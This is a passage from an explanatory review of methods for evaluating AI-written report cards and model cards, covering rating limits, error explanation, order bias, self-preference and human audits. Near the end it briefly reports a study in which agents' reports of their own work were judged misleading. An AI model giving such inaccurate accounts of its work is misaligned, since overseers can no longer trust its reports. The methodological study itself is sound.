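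Volunteers rated how relevant the excerpts were to the question after a model had removed the irrelevant text, which almost guaranteed good ratings. The high scores may reflect the model's selection as much as the card.

This format can't reveal most omissions. Suppose a card doesn't mention that the tested model is poor at optics. A volunteer with a question about circuits sees a relevant excerpt and has no reason to think of optics. A volunteer with an optics question may notice that the excerpt doesn't help much, but can't tell whether the card lacks an entry on optics or the excerpt left it out.

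It can't reveal a wrong overall level either. Suppose the card describes the model as excellent at optics, but the model gets half the optics questions right. About half of the volunteers who see an optics question would find praise next to a right answer, and the excerpt would look accurate. The others would find praise next to a wrong answer, but they couldn't tell whether it was an exception, because excellent models also make mistakes. To judge the claim, a volunteer would need many optics answers, marked right or wrong.

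The ratings also cover only three tested models on six topics, a small part of the main experiments. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination of model and topic received about 13. GPT-4o wrote the rated cards, including the one about itself, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cards for the other tests.

As a control, some volunteers could have rated an excerpt from another model's card alongside the same question and answer. If those excerpts had also averaged above 4, the ratings would mostly reflect clear writing on the right subject.

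### How well models rate text and explain errors

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the volunteers by giving Llama 3.1 70B nearly the same instructions. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the volunteers' was 0.25 to 0.40 for relevance and informativeness, depending on the prompt, and 0.00 to 0.16 for clarity. Showing the model examples of human ratings made little consistent difference.

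The clarity figures look worse than they are, because correlations tend to be low when nearly everyone gives a text 4 or 5. The model's clarity scores differed from the human ones by only about half a point on average, compared with about one point for the other two qualities. But its scores didn't predict which excerpts people would find clearer. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences among the volunteers, though Yang and colleagues don't report how well the volunteers agreed with each other.

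People differ a lot on this kind of scale. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people and three judge models score the same 100 generated documentation cards, half about models and half about datasets. Each card had an unedited version and two edited versions, one edited by GPT-OSS-20B and the other by a Mistral model.

| Average score (1–5) | Edited by GPT-OSS | Edited by Mistral | Unedited |
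|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4.48 | 4.36 | 3.71 |
| Second person | 3.67 | 3.80 | 2.97 |
| Llama judge | 4.10 | 4.63 | 3.13 |
| GPT-OSS judge | 3.02 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| Qwen judge | 4.30 | 3.99 | 3.45 |

The two people differed by about 0.8 points on the cards edited by GPT-OSS, so an average above 4 depends heavily on who gives the scores. Comparisons between versions were more stable. The two people and two of the three judge models clearly preferred the edited cards to the unedited ones, though the third judge, GPT-OSS, hardly distinguished between them. None of the raters could reliably tell which editor was better. A test of report cards should therefore have people and models compare each card with an alternative rather than score it alone.

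A writer model has to work out what went wrong in an answer, which is harder than rating a text. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, tested how well models do this on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, arithmetic and question answering. The researchers had already identified the problem in each output. Strong models of the time named the same problem in about two-thirds of cases (66.3% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B), and the smallest model did so in 30.7%.

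The results varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one for 94.1% of errors in converting pizza orders into a structured format, but for only 19.0% of errors on questions from lifestyle forums. Some of its explanations could not have been correct. When one answer failed an automatic test that looked for a particular phrase, GPT-4o attributed the failure to unnecessary extra text, which can't make such a test fail. The answer failed because the model had written a name in English instead of Russian.

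Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the explanations matched. Similar models were right on 85% to 90% of 50 cases that people had also judged. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was as likely to accept a mismatch as to reject a match, GPT-4o's true success rate would be about 70% to 73%, so grading errors don't explain most of the failures.

The models then had to group similar errors, much as the writer of a report card groups mistakes into sub-topics. Chirkova and colleagues compared the models' groups with human ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical groups. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data with clear groups but only 0.14 on the real errors. People may also group errors differently from one another, so the low score doesn't prove that the model's groups are bad. But it does make statements such as "often confuses units" less reliable,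 because the number of errors of each kind depends on which mistakes the writer model groups together.

This test may overstate how well models analyse errors in practice. The researchers excluded outputs with several problems. They also used only outputs that had already scored badly, so they couldn't measure how often a model invents a fault in a good answer. But newer models may do better than the ones from 2025.

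### Order bias and preference for related text

Yang and colleagues mention that step-by-step reasoning largely removed the effect of order in their matching test, but they don't report how often the judge in the Card Elo test changed its verdict when the cards swapped places. Anyone with the raw verdicts could count this. Suppose the verdict changed for 30 of the 136 pairs of models, and in 25 of these the judge chose the card shown first both times. If the changes were random, the judge would choose the first card both times about as often as the second, and a split of 25 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

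Preference for related text is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer its own model's text simply because that text is better. The test needs judges from several families to score the same texts, preferably alongside people. The scores in *MetaGAI* allow a rough version of this test. The GPT-OSS judge scored the cards edited by GPT-OSS 0.12 points higher than those edited by Mistral. But the first human rater preferred the GPT-OSS-edited cards by the same margin, and the unrelated Qwen judge preferred them by 0.31. The Llama judge preferred the Mistral-edited cards by 0.53. The judges differ so much that a preference of 0.12 could easily be unrelated to family.

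This doesn't rule out self-preference. Zhang and colleagues weren't testing for it and had only one judge related to an editor. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper reporting that models recognise and favour their own writing. No one seems to have measured how large this effect is for report cards.

### When writer, judge and tested model are related

The models tested in the Report Cards experiments included GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, and Llama 3.1 405B, which was also the guesser in the matching test. How this overlap matters depends on which roles a model or its relatives share.

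If the writer model is related to the tested model, it may make the same errors and describe a wrong answer as a strength. Reference answers largely prevent this. If the judge is related to the writer model, it may misread an answer in the same way and approve a false claim. If two models each misread 10% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same answer only 1% of the time, but if they are the same model, the judge may repeat nearly all of the writer's mistakes. A judge related to the tested model may also favour its answers, which affects any reference ranking based on the judge's opinion, as in the grammar task.

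A jury that includes the writer reduces these problems less than its size suggests. In the study of generated model cards, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the writer and one of the jurors. If three independent jurors each catch 80% of false claims, a majority vote catches about 90%. If one of them wrote the text and never flags its own errors, a majority requires both of the others to flag a false claim, so the jury catches only 64%.

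The usual remedies each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | Opinions about well-known models | Clues in the style of the text |
| Swapped order | Preference for the first or second text | Every bias that doesn't depend on position |
| Unrelated judges | Preference for related text, and mistakes particular to one family | Mistakes that most models make |
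| Objective answers | Dependence on a judge's opinion of what is right | Mistakes in interpreting the claims |
| Human audit of a random sample | Not knowing how often the judge is wrong | Uncertainty from the small sample, and human mistakes |

The Card Elo test already used hidden names and swapped the order of the cards. Because the name Bob always comes before Claire in the prompt, swapping the cards also cancels any preference for one of the names. But swapping can't recover which card the judge really prefers. In the example with 30 reversals, 22% of the pairs end in a draw.

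Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes, since companies train their models on similar text. Blandfort and Pawar found that the MMLU subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others too. Three judges may therefore agree on a wrong verdict about a difficult physics answer, and their agreement would look more convincing than it should.

Objective answers, where they exist, are the strongest protection against an unreliable judge. In the study of agents' reviews, the judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and three of the twelve tested models were also Claude models. The finding that 67.9% of runs were incomplete came from the logs, so the judge can't have affected it. But the judge could have affected how many reports counted as misleading, which makes the comparison between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna less certain.

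A human audit must include claims that the judge approved as well as those it flagged. Suppose a set of cards contains 1,000 claims, and the judge flags 100 as unsupported. People check all 100 and confirm that 70 are unsupported. They then check a random 60 of the 900 approved claims and find that six are unsupported. This suggests that the judge missed about 90 unsupported claims (95% interval roughly 40 to 180), more than the 70 it caught.

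The auditors should see the relevant answers but not the judge's verdict, which might influence them. At least two people should also check some of the same claims independently, so that the judge's agreement with a person can be compared with how often people agree with each other. On the research reports, a judge model agreed with one person on 56% of its scores, close to the 58% on which two people agreed.
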